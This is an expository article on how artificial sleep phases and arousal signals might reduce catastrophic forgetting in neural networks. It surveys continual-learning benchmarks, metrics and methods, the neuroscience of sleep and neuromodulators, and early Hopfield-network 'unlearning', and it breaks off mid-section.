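# Sleep-wake cycles and arousal as mechanisms for continual learning in artificial agents

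## What does it mean for a network to forget, and how is it measured?

Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks, or a changing stream of data, with one system and without retraining it from scratch. Artificial neural networks do this badly. When a network learns a second task, it tends to lose most of its skill at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People and other animals also forget, but seldom so abruptly. Neuroscientists suspect that sleep is part of the reason, since the sleeping brain replays patterns of activity from earlier waking hours. Arousal, the brain's overall level of alertness and responsiveness, may matter too. Several lines of research now add artificial versions of both to neural networks. The version of sleep is a period without new input in which the network changes its own weights or memory, and the version of arousal is a global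 signal that turns the network's responsiveness up or down. Researchers usually claim that these additions reduce forgetting, but judging that claim takes some care because they measure forgetting in several ways that do not always give the same result.

### How a second task overwrites the first

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit drives the next. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function L measures the error on the current training data, and each step changes the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces it: θ ← θ − γ∇L(θ), where γ is the learning rate. Once data from task B replace those from task A, the loss no longer includes the error on A, so training adjusts the weights that both tasks share to reduce the error on B, regardless of the effect on A.

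A toy network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 1), and training from zero converges to w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Task B is to output 0 on the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the output on this input, so gradient descent moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now solves B, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, and training that alternates between A and B converges to them.

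Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that networks of realistic size also forget when trained on tasks in sequence, but can learn both tasks when the examples are interleaved. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain the forgetting. They also recount that its severity came as a surprise. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic losses after even a little training on new data.

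A network must change its weights to learn, and it forgets when it changes weights that matter for earlier learning. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the root of the problem. A learner therefore has to balance stability (keeping what it has learned) against plasticity (learning new things). A frozen network is perfectly stable but learns nothing. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls this failure to learn new tasks intransigence, and measures it as the performance gap on a new task between the continual learner and a reference network that had access to all the data. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain sequential training forgets the most but is the least intransigent, while methods that hold the weights in place are more intransigent.

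Researchers disagree about how tight the trade-off has to be. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large model with spare capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, much as the toy network could have moved to (0, 1). It reports that forgetting depends on capacity, dataset size and learning rates. Some forgetting can also help. In the experiments in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025), networks trained most efficiently when they forgot a moderate amount.

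### Three versions of the same test

The running example is split MNIST. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The split version divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and the network learns the tasks one after another. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) showed in *Three types of incremental learning* that the network can then be tested in three ways, and that the choice greatly affects the results.

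- In task-incremental learning the network receives the identity of the task along with the image. It only has to decide, for instance, whether this is a 0 or a 1.
- In domain-incremental learning the task identity is missing, but every task has the same possible answers. With split MNIST, the question becomes whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair (even or odd, if the pairs run in order).
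- In class-incremental learning the identity is missing and the answers differ between tasks, so the network must choose among all ten digits.

Ordinary sequential training scored 84.3% on the task-incremental version, 60.1% on the domain-incremental one, where guessing gives 50%, and 19.9% on the class-incremental one. The last score is what a network gets if it remembers only the final pair of digits and labels every other digit as one of those two. A network trained on all the digits together reached 98.2%. Most class-incremental results in this field fall between 19.9% and 98.2%.

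Class-incremental learning is the hardest because keeping each old skill intact is not enough. A network may still tell 0 from 1 perfectly after learning to tell 2 from 3, but its training never required it to tell 1 from 2. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suspect that a learner can acquire such distinctions only by comparing classes from different tasks, either during training or when classifying.

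The task-incremental version, by contrast, is easy to pass in an uninteresting way. If the task identity is available, one can train a small separate network for each task and forget nothing. This approach scored 99.6% on split MNIST, which makes it a fairer baseline than the 84.3% from sequential training. Most of the methods in the comparison scored lower than the separate networks.

Other benchmarks construct their tasks differently. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels in a new fixed way each time; rotated MNIST turns the images by a different angle for each task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. Researchers usually split these datasets into groups of classes. Results do not carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. In *Three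 scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), EWC, a method explained below, reached 94% on domain-incremental permuted MNIST but 64% on domain-incremental split MNIST.

### Scoring what remains

Most measures start from a table of accuracies, with one row for each stage of training and one column for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, call it R, where Rᵢⱼ is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in per cent:

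| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 94 | 92 | |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 80 | 96 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (60 + 80 + 96) / 3 ≈ 78.7%.

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from just after the network learned each one to the end of training. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60% on one earlier task and from 92% to 80% on another, backward transfer is ((60 − 90) + (80 − 92)) / 2 = −21 points. A positive value means that later learning improved accuracy on the earlier tasks.

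Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting as the best accuracy the network ever had on a task minus its final accuracy, which here averages ((94 − 60) + (92 − 80)) / 2 = 23 points. This is two points more than the loss measured by backward transfer, because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 94, and backward transfer doesn't count gains that are later lost. Some papers instead compute "forgetting" from the accuracy just after learning, which makes it backward transfer with the sign reversed and would give 21 here.

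None of these measures is enough on its own. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average accuracy as one that scores 100% and 0%. A frozen network has a forgetting score of zero, though it learns nothing new. The average also doesn't show how well the network did on each task when it was new, so an evaluation needs at least the average, one measure of forgetting, and the accuracy on each task just after it was learned.

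Accuracy records only whether the network's top answer is right, so it can stay the same while the network's confidence in that answer falls. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) instead tracks the rank and probability of the correct class, and reports changes that accuracy misses. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) tests a network after giving it a few examples of each task, which measures how quickly it can adapt to that task as well as how it scores unaided. Sanati and colleagues propose updating a learner on data drawn from its own predictions instead of using task scores. Such data contain nothing new, so if the predictions shift on average, the update has destroyed information.

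### The dip between tests

The rows of R come from tests at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every update instead. They found that performance on earlier tasks drops sharply at the start of a new task, then partly recovers, and they named this drop the stability gap. Their network learned Mini-ImageNet in 20 groups of classes while rehearsing stored examples of earlier groups. Average accuracy was 32.9% in the end-of-task tests, but in the update-by-update tests the lowest accuracy on each earlier group averaged 0.5%.

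They explain the drop by looking at the gradients. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored old examples, so these contribute almost no gradient and the new data determine nearly all of the change in the weights. The old examples produce enough error to pull the weights back only after performance on the old tasks has fallen. Part of what looks like remembering is therefore relearning. Methods that penalise weight changes have the same problem, since the penalty is zero until the weights have moved. Better rehearsal may not prevent the drop, since *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found it even with an ideal approximation to the loss on all tasks together.

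A network that learns in a wake phase and repairs itself in a sleep phase may lose its old skills while awake and regain them after sleep. Tests run only after sleep will not show this loss. The loss matters only if someone needs the old skills before they return, as they would with a working robot.

### The standard remedies

Work on sleep and arousal usually compares itself with a handful of established methods.

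Weight-protecting penalties discourage changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds ½λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² to the loss, where θ* are the weights at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the network's predictions are to weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same form of penalty but estimates importance during training. In the toy network, EWC with λ = 1 ends at w₁ = 0.25, w₂ = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on both tasks. Its penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁.

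Projection methods remove the part of each weight change that would disturb earlier tasks. Orthogonal weights modification (OWM) allows only changes at right angles to the inputs of earlier tasks. In the toy problem, this means w₂ must rise by as much as w₁ falls, so the weights reach (0, 1), which solves both tasks. Each new task leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change.

Rehearsal methods train a network on stored examples of earlier tasks. Experience replay (ER) mixes them into the new data. iCaRL also uses them at test time, when it assigns an image to the class whose stored examples' average internal features are closest to the image's. DER++ stores the network's original outputs with the labels and trains it to reproduce both.

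In generative replay, a second network learns to imitate earlier inputs, and a saved copy of the old classifier labels the imitations, so the method stores no examples.

The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues covered most of these. The figures are average final accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
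|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | nothing | 84.3 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| EWC | old weights, importances | 99.1 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| SI | old weights, importances | 99.2 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| Generative replay | a generator | 99.5 | 90.4 | 9.7 |
| ER | 100 images per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | 100 images per class | not applicable | 92.5 | 37.8 |
| Joint training | everything | 99.7 | 98.2 | 49.8 |

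EWC and SI perform very well in one column and very poorly in the next. Generative replay does well on digits but hardly beats sequential training on photographs, which are much harder to generate. Rehearsal also outperforms penalties well outside image recognition. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), networks that identified hand gestures from muscle signals lost 1.8 to 5.8 points of accuracy with replay. With EWC they lost 16.2 to 28.5 points, about as much as with no method to prevent forgetting.

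### What was kept, and how much extra training?

For every result in the sections that follow, we can ask what old data the method kept and how many extra updates it made.

The first matters because replaying even a small amount of old data can greatly improve the score. The ER buffer for split MNIST held 1,000 images, under 2% of the training set, and it raised the class-incremental score from 19.9% to 88.8% without a sleep phase. A sleep method that stores examples therefore has to beat plain rehearsal with the same buffer. Generators also count as stored material, and in that comparison the methods with generators used up to three times as many parameters as the others. Pretraining counts too, and the CIFAR-100 networks started with layers already trained on CIFAR-10.

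Old data may also do more than prevent forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, split image collections into four random chunks and trained a network on them in turn, saving a copy after each. A classifier that used all the copies together had, by construction, forgotten nothing, but it still did worse than a network trained at every stage on all the chunks seen so far, with the same number of updates. They attribute the gap to never training on the chunks together. Rehearsal recovers some of the benefit of doing so. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, storing about 15% of each chunk matched the classifier that used the saved copies, and storing 30% closed half of the remaining gap to the network trained on all the chunks. When a sleep phase mixes old examples with new ones, some of the benefit may therefore come from the mixing and not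 depend on the sleep phase.

A sleep phase adds training updates, which can raise scores by themselves, and this is easy to overlook. One way to compare methods fairly is what *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) calls compute-equivalent replay, in which the model sees one fewer new token for every old token it sees again. Controlling for computation can reverse how methods rank. When *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) capped the computation available at each step, simple experience replay beat all the more elaborate methods in the test.

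The timing of updates can matter as well as their number. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a language model on a succession of subjects, including logic, mathematics and code. One replay method averaged 48.3 on nine benchmarks when seven replay steps per stage were shared among all earlier subjects, and 50.6 when each earlier subject got seven steps. Saving all the replay for a single block at the end gave 49.9, and lengthening that block until the step counts matched did not help. The difference between replaying at each stage and replaying at the end is less than a point, but it comes from when the replay took place, which is one of the things a sleep phase changes.

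## What do sleep and arousal do for memory in the brain?

Mammals do much of their replay while they sleep, when little new input reaches the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed several explanations of what this replay does, what else changes during sleep, and how arousal affects both. Engineers have borrowed from most of these explanations, although researchers still dispute parts of each.

Mammals have two main kinds of sleep. Non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep makes up about 80% of an adult's sleep, and its deepest part produces large, slow waves in electrical recordings of the brain. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the recordings look more like those of waking. People alternate between the two in cycles of about 90 minutes, as *Sleep smart* describes, and the REM periods get longer as the night goes on.

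### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain divides learning between two systems. The neocortex, the outer layer that handles perception, language and thought, changes its connections only slightly with each experience. It can therefore learn what many experiences have in common, but a single event changes it too little to be recalled. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, changes its connections substantially after one or a few experiences.

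In this account, a memory moves from one system to the other in three steps:

1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and the hippocampus stores a compressed version of it. Only a few hippocampal neurons take part, and they respond to particular combinations of features. Similar events therefore overlap very little, and storing one does little damage to another.
2. During recall, rest or sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the stored version, and its connections back to the neocortex recreate the original pattern there.
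3. Each recreation changes the cortical connections a little. After many of them, mixed in with reactivations of other memories, the neocortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

This is a form of consolidation, the process that makes recent, fragile learning last alongside older learning. The mixing matters for the same reason as in the toy network, which solved both tasks when its training alternated between them. Repetition also removes detail. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched the first moon landing at a family reunion. If the memory comes back many times in different contexts, the neocortex may eventually retain Neil Armstrong's words but nothing about the reunion.

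The main evidence comes from brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgeon had removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. HM had great difficulty forming new memories of events and had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories seemed intact. Experiments on rats gave a clearer result. When experimenters destroyed the hippocampus within a day of an experience, the rats' memory of it was no better than chance, but when they waited longer, the rats remembered much more. McClelland and colleagues point out that this rules out a simpler explanation, in which both systems store a copy at the time of learning and the copies then fade. In that case, rats without a hippocampus would remember older experiences worse than recent ones.

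Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* that overlapping information can interfere with memories of facts and events in some patients with amnesia. This is a mild form of the interference that occurs in neural networks.

Evidence for replay comes from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Hayes and colleagues recount that recordings in 1989 and 1994 found that place cells active while rats did a task were active again when the rats slept afterward. Later recordings found that the cells also fired in the same order, and that replay in the hippocampus was coordinated with replay in the visual cortex. Rats in a maze with two choices also replayed shortcuts they had never taken, so replay is not an exact copy of experience.

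In NREM sleep, most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which many hippocampal neurons fire together. Animals remember less when experimenters detect and disrupt ripples as they happen after learning. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites an experiment in which prolonging the ripples improved memory and cutting them short impaired it. These experiments show that ripples contribute to memory, which recordings alone could not show.

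One of several disputes is whether sleep actively improves memory or helps only because the sleeper takes in nothing new that could interfere. The review chapter *Memory evolution during sleep* (2025) reports that newer findings challenge the idea that reduced interference is the only benefit. The distinction matters for artificial networks because a network doesn't change when training stops, so a sleep phase can improve what it retains only if some active process runs during it.

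It is also unclear what sleep adds to quiet waking, since replay occurs in both. In *Sleep*, a review that treats replay as the basic mechanism of consolidation, Brodt, Inostroza and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear how consolidation differs between sleep and waking. In the experiments in *Offline ensemble co-reactivation*, the reactivation that links one memory to another happened mostly while the animals were awake.

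Timing is another problem. According to Hayes and colleagues, replay of a recent experience fades within hours, but a memory can take months or years to become fully independent of the hippocampus. *The Engram's Dark Horse* describes a similar mismatch as a major criticism of the idea that replay in sequence drives consolidation. Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* found that skills replay in the striatum, a region involved in movement and habit, without needing the hippocampus, and that this replay predicted how much the mice in the study later improved. The brain may therefore have several systems that each replay their own kind of learning.

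### What REM sleep might add

Researchers know less about REM sleep than about NREM sleep. Hayes and colleagues collect behavioural studies that link NREM sleep to storing recent facts and events, and REM sleep to finding general patterns, organising existing knowledge and preventing interference between memories. For motor skills, the studies link NREM to simple sequences and REM to complex ones. NREM dominates the early part of the night and REM the later part, which suggests that the brain first transfers new memories and then integrates them with old ones.

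Most of this evidence consists of associations between sleep stages and later test scores. Comparing the two halves of the night can't isolate what REM does, because late sleep not only contains more REM but also follows hours of NREM and comes at a different time of day. PsyPost's *Scientists discover previously unknown brainwave chains that organize memory during REM sleep* describes recordings in which the hippocampal neurons most strongly silenced during certain NREM events were also the ones that took part in newly found REM events, and their baseline firing rose over the sleep session. REM may therefore also work with NREM to adjust how easily memory circuits respond, a kind of maintenance that would not require REM to replay or recombine anything.

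According to the review *The Engram's Dark Horse*, the relative contributions of REM and NREM sleep to memory consolidation in the hippocampus are largely unknown. Hayes and colleagues found in 2021 that deep learning research had concentrated on NREM-like replay and ignored REM.

### Does sleep weaken connections or strengthen them?

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which doesn't depend on replay, more than two decades ago. They argue that, on balance, learning while awake strengthens synapses, the connections between neurons, and that this can't continue indefinitely because synapses near their maximum strength leave no room for further learning. Sleep then weakens synapses broadly, a process known as synaptic downscaling.

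Suppose the strongest possible synapse has a strength of 1, and two synapses end the day at 0.9 and 0.3. The first can grow by only 0.1. If sleep multiplies both strengths by 0.8, they become 0.72 and 0.24. The first can then grow by 0.28, and it is still three times as strong as the second. Uniform scaling thus restores the ability to learn without changing relative strengths. To improve a memory as well, sleep would have to weaken some synapses by a larger fraction than others, or weaken unimportant ones until they have no effect.

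Several kinds of measurement support a net weakening of synapses during sleep. After sleep, synapses are smaller than after waking, electrical responses are weaker, and synapses contain fewer of the receptors that make them strong. *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions* (Driessen, Squarcio et al., 2025) also describes evidence that the weakening is selective. When mice slept after learning to run on a complex wheel, synapses not involved in the task weakened, and the amount of weakening correlated with how much the mice improved.

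Other experiments found strengthening. In 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues reported that when mice slept after learning to balance on a rotating rod, particular branches of their neurons grew new spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses. Sleep deprivation reduced this growth. Hayes and colleagues review studies in which neurons related to a learned movement became more active after sleep and unrelated ones became less active. The 2026 review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes outcomes in NREM sleep that range from selective weakening to strengthening of specific pathways.

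These findings don't necessarily contradict one another. If sleep strengthens a few synapses and weakens most of the rest, an average over a whole region will show weakening. The stricter version of the hypothesis, in which sleep only weakens synapses and waking does all the strengthening, is harder to reconcile with the growth of new spines during sleep. The stricter version suggests an algorithm that only shrinks a network's weights during sleep, while the other suggests one that also trains some of them upwards.

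### How the brain tracks its need for sleep

Animals that stay awake longer than usual sleep more deeply afterward and often for longer. Sleep researchers explain this with sleep pressure, a need for sleep that builds while an animal is awake and falls while it sleeps. In the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982, sleep pressure (Process S) interacts with a daily rhythm from the body's internal clock (Process C). The clock sets an upper and a lower threshold, which rise and fall over the day. A person falls asleep when the pressure reaches the upper threshold and wakes when it reaches the lower one.

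The model describes the pressure S, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two curves. Starting from a value S₀:

- while awake, S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/τ₁)
- while asleep, S(t) = S₀e^(−t/τ₂)

Here t is the time spent in that state, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how fast the pressure rises and falls. If τ₁ is 18 hours and τ₂ is 4 hours, close to the usual estimates for humans, a person who sleeps eight hours every night wakes with a pressure of about 0.08 and goes to bed at 0.62. Staying up for an extra 24 hours raises it to 0.90, and eight hours of sleep then lower it to 0.12. One night of deeper sleep can therefore make up for most of a missed night.

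Researchers estimate sleep pressure from slow-wave activity, the power of the slow waves in NREM sleep. Slow-wave activity rises after sleep deprivation and declines as the animal sleeps. In the mice that Driessen and colleagues studied, it rebounded strongly after five hours without sleep.

The physical basis of sleep pressure is less clear. The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis attributes it to the accumulated strength of synapses. *Wake-activated neuronal populations that regulate sleep drive* instead found cells that respond to lost sleep in two regions deep in the mouse brain. Activating them produced sleep that resembled recovery sleep, and inhibiting them removed the extra tendency to sleep that deprivation usually causes. Both explanations could be right if these cells respond to a signal from the cortex. Engineers face a similar choice with artificial agents. They could start a sleep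 phase based on a measurement of the network's weights or on a separate counter of how much it has learned.

### Can part of the brain sleep?

Sleep doesn't always involve the whole brain. Dolphins and some birds sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays alert. Rats and people that stay awake for a long time also show local sleep, in which some neurons briefly fall silent while the rest of the brain stays awake. *Global and Regional Vigilance* suggests that researchers may be using the same term for two phenomena with different mechanisms. The brief silences can impair performance if they occur in a region the animal needs at that moment.

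In NREM sleep, groups of cortical neurons alternate between ON periods, when they fire, and OFF periods, when nearly all of them fall silent. Driessen and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, June 2026) tested whether OFF periods could serve some of the functions of sleep. They kept mice awake for five hours and, in roughly the last half hour, used pulses of light to impose OFF periods on a patch of cortex in one hemisphere. The light activated inhibitory neurons in ten mice and directly silenced excitatory neurons in nine others.

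When the mice then slept, slow-wave activity was lower in the treated patch than in the matching patch on the other side of the brain, as if the treated patch had already slept. To test whether reduced firing alone could explain this, the researchers lowered firing by a similar amount in six more mice without making the neurons alternate between ON and OFF. Slow-wave activity in later sleep didn't change significantly, so the pattern of activity mattered more than the reduction in firing.

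In another experiment, mice received the treatment and then no sleep, and synapses on the treated side had fewer receptors of a type that indicates synaptic strength. To test memory, mice were allowed to explore a floor with a single texture for 15 minutes. A day later they could choose between that texture and a new one, which mice tend to explore if they remember the old one. Mice that lost an hour of sleep after the first session did worse than mice that slept, but mice that lost the same hour and received induced OFF periods on both sides of the brain did as well as those that slept.

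This is strong evidence that the alternating activity, and not just the state of being asleep, reduces local sleep pressure. The evidence about memory is more limited. The researchers used the reduced-firing control only for sleep pressure and synchrony, so it doesn't rule out that rest alone would have helped the synapses or the memory. They also tested only one memory, with no second task that could have overwritten it. Among outside neuroscientists quoted in *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026), Luis de Lecea said it is unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex, and Adrien Peyrache said nobody yet knows whether treating one region can affect the whole brain's need for sleep.

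### Noradrenaline: gain and reset

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond and learn, and they largely set the brain's level of arousal. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 16,000 neurons on each side of the human brainstem, supplies all the noradrenaline in the cerebral cortex and hippocampus. Its neurons fire fastest in waking, more slowly in NREM sleep, and almost not at all in REM sleep.

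Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, argue that noradrenaline changes gain, a factor that scales how strongly a neuron responds to its input. They illustrate it with a standard unit from neural networks:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

With a gain of 1, an input of +1 produces an activation of 0.73 and an input of −1 produces 0.27. With a gain of 3, the same inputs produce 0.95 and 0.05. Higher gain makes active units more active and inhibited units less active, which increases the contrast between them.

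Aston-Jones and Cohen's adaptive gain theory distinguishes two modes of firing in the waking brain, both seen in recordings from monkeys. In the phasic mode, the locus coeruleus fires a short burst when the animal reaches a decision. The burst briefly raises gain, meaning how strongly neurons respond to their input, and helps the animal respond accurately. In the tonic mode, baseline firing is high, the bursts disappear and the animal becomes more distractible. Aston-Jones and Cohen think this mode is useful when a task stops being rewarding, because constantly raised gain makes the animal more responsive to other things, so it explores alternatives. Together, the two modes would explain why people and animals perform best at intermediate levels of arousal.

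In *Network reset* (2005), Sebastien Bouret and Susan Sara proposed a different explanation for bursts from the locus coeruleus. In crustaceans, neuromodulators can abruptly interrupt a neural circuit's activity and reorganise its neurons into a new circuit. Bouret and Sara suggest that the bursts do something similar in mammals when the situation changes and the animal has to act differently. Their reset theory differs from the adaptive gain theory, in which a burst helps the animal complete its current response.

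Both theories treat the locus coeruleus as a source of a fairly general signal. But Poe, Foote and colleagues (2020), in *Locus coeruleus*, review more recent studies that found groups of its neurons with separate targets, such as one group that projects to fear circuits and another that projects to pain-relief circuits. The system may be able to signal to the whole brain in some circumstances and to particular regions in others. An artificial network with a single global gain signal therefore reflects the older, simpler view.

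Neither theory was mainly about forgetting. Aston-Jones and Cohen intended theirs to cover internal responses, such as encoding information into long-term memory, but the experiments they discuss are about performance on a task in progress. The idea that gain or resets can protect earlier learning is a further hypothesis, which engineers have tested more directly than neuroscientists have.

### Acetylcholine: taking in or storing away

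Michael Hasselmo's theory of acetylcholine, developed in the 1990s, starts from a conflict between storing and replaying memories in the hippocampus. Storing a new experience accurately requires the hippocampus to respond to outside input, while replaying an old one requires its neurons to excite one another and send the result back to the cortex. If both happen at once, old memories contaminate the new one.

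Hasselmo proposed that acetylcholine switches the brain between encoding and consolidation. High acetylcholine, as in active waking, weakens the connections among hippocampal neurons and from the hippocampus back to the cortex, but leaves the connections into the hippocampus strong. It also makes synapses easier to change, and so favours encoding. In deep NREM sleep, acetylcholine falls and the weakened connections recover, so stored patterns can spread back to the cortex, which favours consolidation.

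Steffen Gais and Jan Born tested this in 2004. During the early part of the night, which is rich in deep NREM sleep, they gave sleepers a drug that raises acetylcholine. Sleep then helped less than usual with word pairs the sleepers had learned beforehand, but it helped as much as usual with their skill at tracing shapes in a mirror. This fits the theory, since word pairs depend on the hippocampus and mirror tracing does not.

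REM sleep is harder for the theory to explain because, as *The Engram's Dark Horse* notes, acetylcholine is at least as high in REM as in waking. If low acetylcholine were necessary for all consolidation, REM could not contribute to it. The theory can accommodate REM if REM and non-REM sleep do different things, but whether they do is unresolved. The induced OFF periods raise a related doubt, because mice benefited from them while awake, when acetylcholine and noradrenaline are normally high. Driessen and colleagues infer that low levels may make it easier for OFF periods to occur but may not be necessary for synapses to weaken. However, they assumed the levels were high and did not measure them.

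Pairing each neuromodulator with a single function is also a simplification. Mei and colleagues emphasise that several neuromodulators usually contribute to the same function and interact with one another.

### Keeping old and new memories apart

A sleeping brain replays both old and new memories, which could interfere with each other. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025), Chang, Tang and colleagues tested whether the brain avoids this by replaying them at different times. Many theorists have assumed that it instead interleaves them at random, much as rehearsal does. The 2025 study provides the closest link so far between arousal and protection from interference.

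Mice often sleep with their eyes open, so researchers could measure the pupils of sleeping mice while recording from many hippocampal neurons. During NREM sleep the pupils widened and narrowed in cycles of about a minute. Ripples occurred throughout, but replay of recent experiences occurred mostly when the pupils were small, and replay of older experiences occurred more often when the pupils were large.

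The researchers then disrupted ripples either only when the pupils were small or only when they were large. Chang and Tang's summary, *Window to the soul* (2025), describes the task, in which mice searched for sugar hidden in one of many holes in a board. The mice learned one location over several days and then learned a new one. Disrupting small-pupil ripples during the sleep that followed impaired memory of the new location but not of the familiar one. Disrupting large-pupil ripples had no effect on behaviour.

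The experiment shows that new memories depend on ripples in one part of the cycle. It doesn't show that replaying old and new memories separately prevents interference, because the researchers disrupted ripples and did not force the two kinds of memory to replay together. The purpose of replaying older memories is also uncertain, since disrupting ripples in the large-pupil periods caused no measurable loss. A longer experiment, or one in which the new learning conflicted more strongly with the old, might detect a loss.

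*Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* connects pupil size to arousal by treating it as a sign of activity in the locus coeruleus. It also describes other work in which noradrenaline rose and fell slowly during NREM sleep, and the size of these fluctuations predicted memory performance. Slow changes in arousal could therefore determine which memories the brain replays at a given moment.

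Related studies support parts of this account. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 25 people learning a sequence of movements, and found that replay during rest breaks coincided with smaller pupils. In *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain*, Castelli and colleagues found two types of ripple. One reactivates recent experiences, while the content of the other shifts from older to newer ones. The brain may therefore separate the replay of older and newer memories by ripple type as well as in time.

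Engineers usually translate these biological ideas as follows:

| Biological idea | Usual artificial counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fast hippocampus, slow cortex | A memory buffer or generator that supplies examples to train the main network |
| NREM replay | Offline training on recent examples, or noise that reactivates a trained network |
| REM integration | A second sleep stage that trains on generated or mixed examples |
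| Synaptic downscaling | Shrinking all the weights, or removing the weakest |
| Sleep pressure | A counter or threshold that starts a sleep phase |
| Local sleep | Taking some units offline while the others keep working |
| Noradrenaline as gain | A factor that multiplies the input to many units at once |
| Network reset | A signal that a task has changed, which triggers a switch in the network's state |
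| Acetylcholine as a switch | Alternation between learning from input and training on replay |
| Separate replay of old and new memories | Training on old and new examples in separate blocks |

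## How did sleep first enter neural network research?

Sleep entered neural network research in July 1983 through two articles in the same issue of *Nature*. In *The function of dream sleep*, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that REM sleep rids the cortex of unwanted patterns of activity. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer reported that a very similar procedure improved the memory of a small artificial network. They had developed it independently and without sleep in mind. Both groups were concerned with networks that hold too many memories at once, which is a different problem from new training overwriting what a network learned earlier.

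### Dreaming in order to forget

Crick and Mitchison started from networks that store many associations in the same connections. If the patterns in such a network are too many or overlap too much, it may produce bizarre combinations of what it has learned, fall into the same few states whatever the input, or respond to inputs that should have no effect. They called these failures fantasy, obsession and hallucination, and thought a growing, learning brain could not avoid them.

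Crick and Mitchison's remedy was to cut the network off from its inputs and outputs, stimulate it at random, and weaken whatever activity results. REM sleep seemed to fit, since the brain is then largely isolated but very active, and the brain stem sends bursts of stimulation to the forebrain. They called the weakening reverse learning, because a synapse that would grow stronger to store a memory grows weaker instead. "We dream in order to forget," they wrote. As evidence that REM sleep does something important, they noted that newborns may spend eight hours a day in it and that animals deprived of it usually make up for it later. Neither fact shows that REM sleep weakens synapses.

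### False memories in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight Tᵢⱼ between every pair. To store a set of patterns, it adds up the products of the units' values:

Tᵢⱼ = Σₛ μᵢˢ μⱼˢ, with Tᵢᵢ = 0

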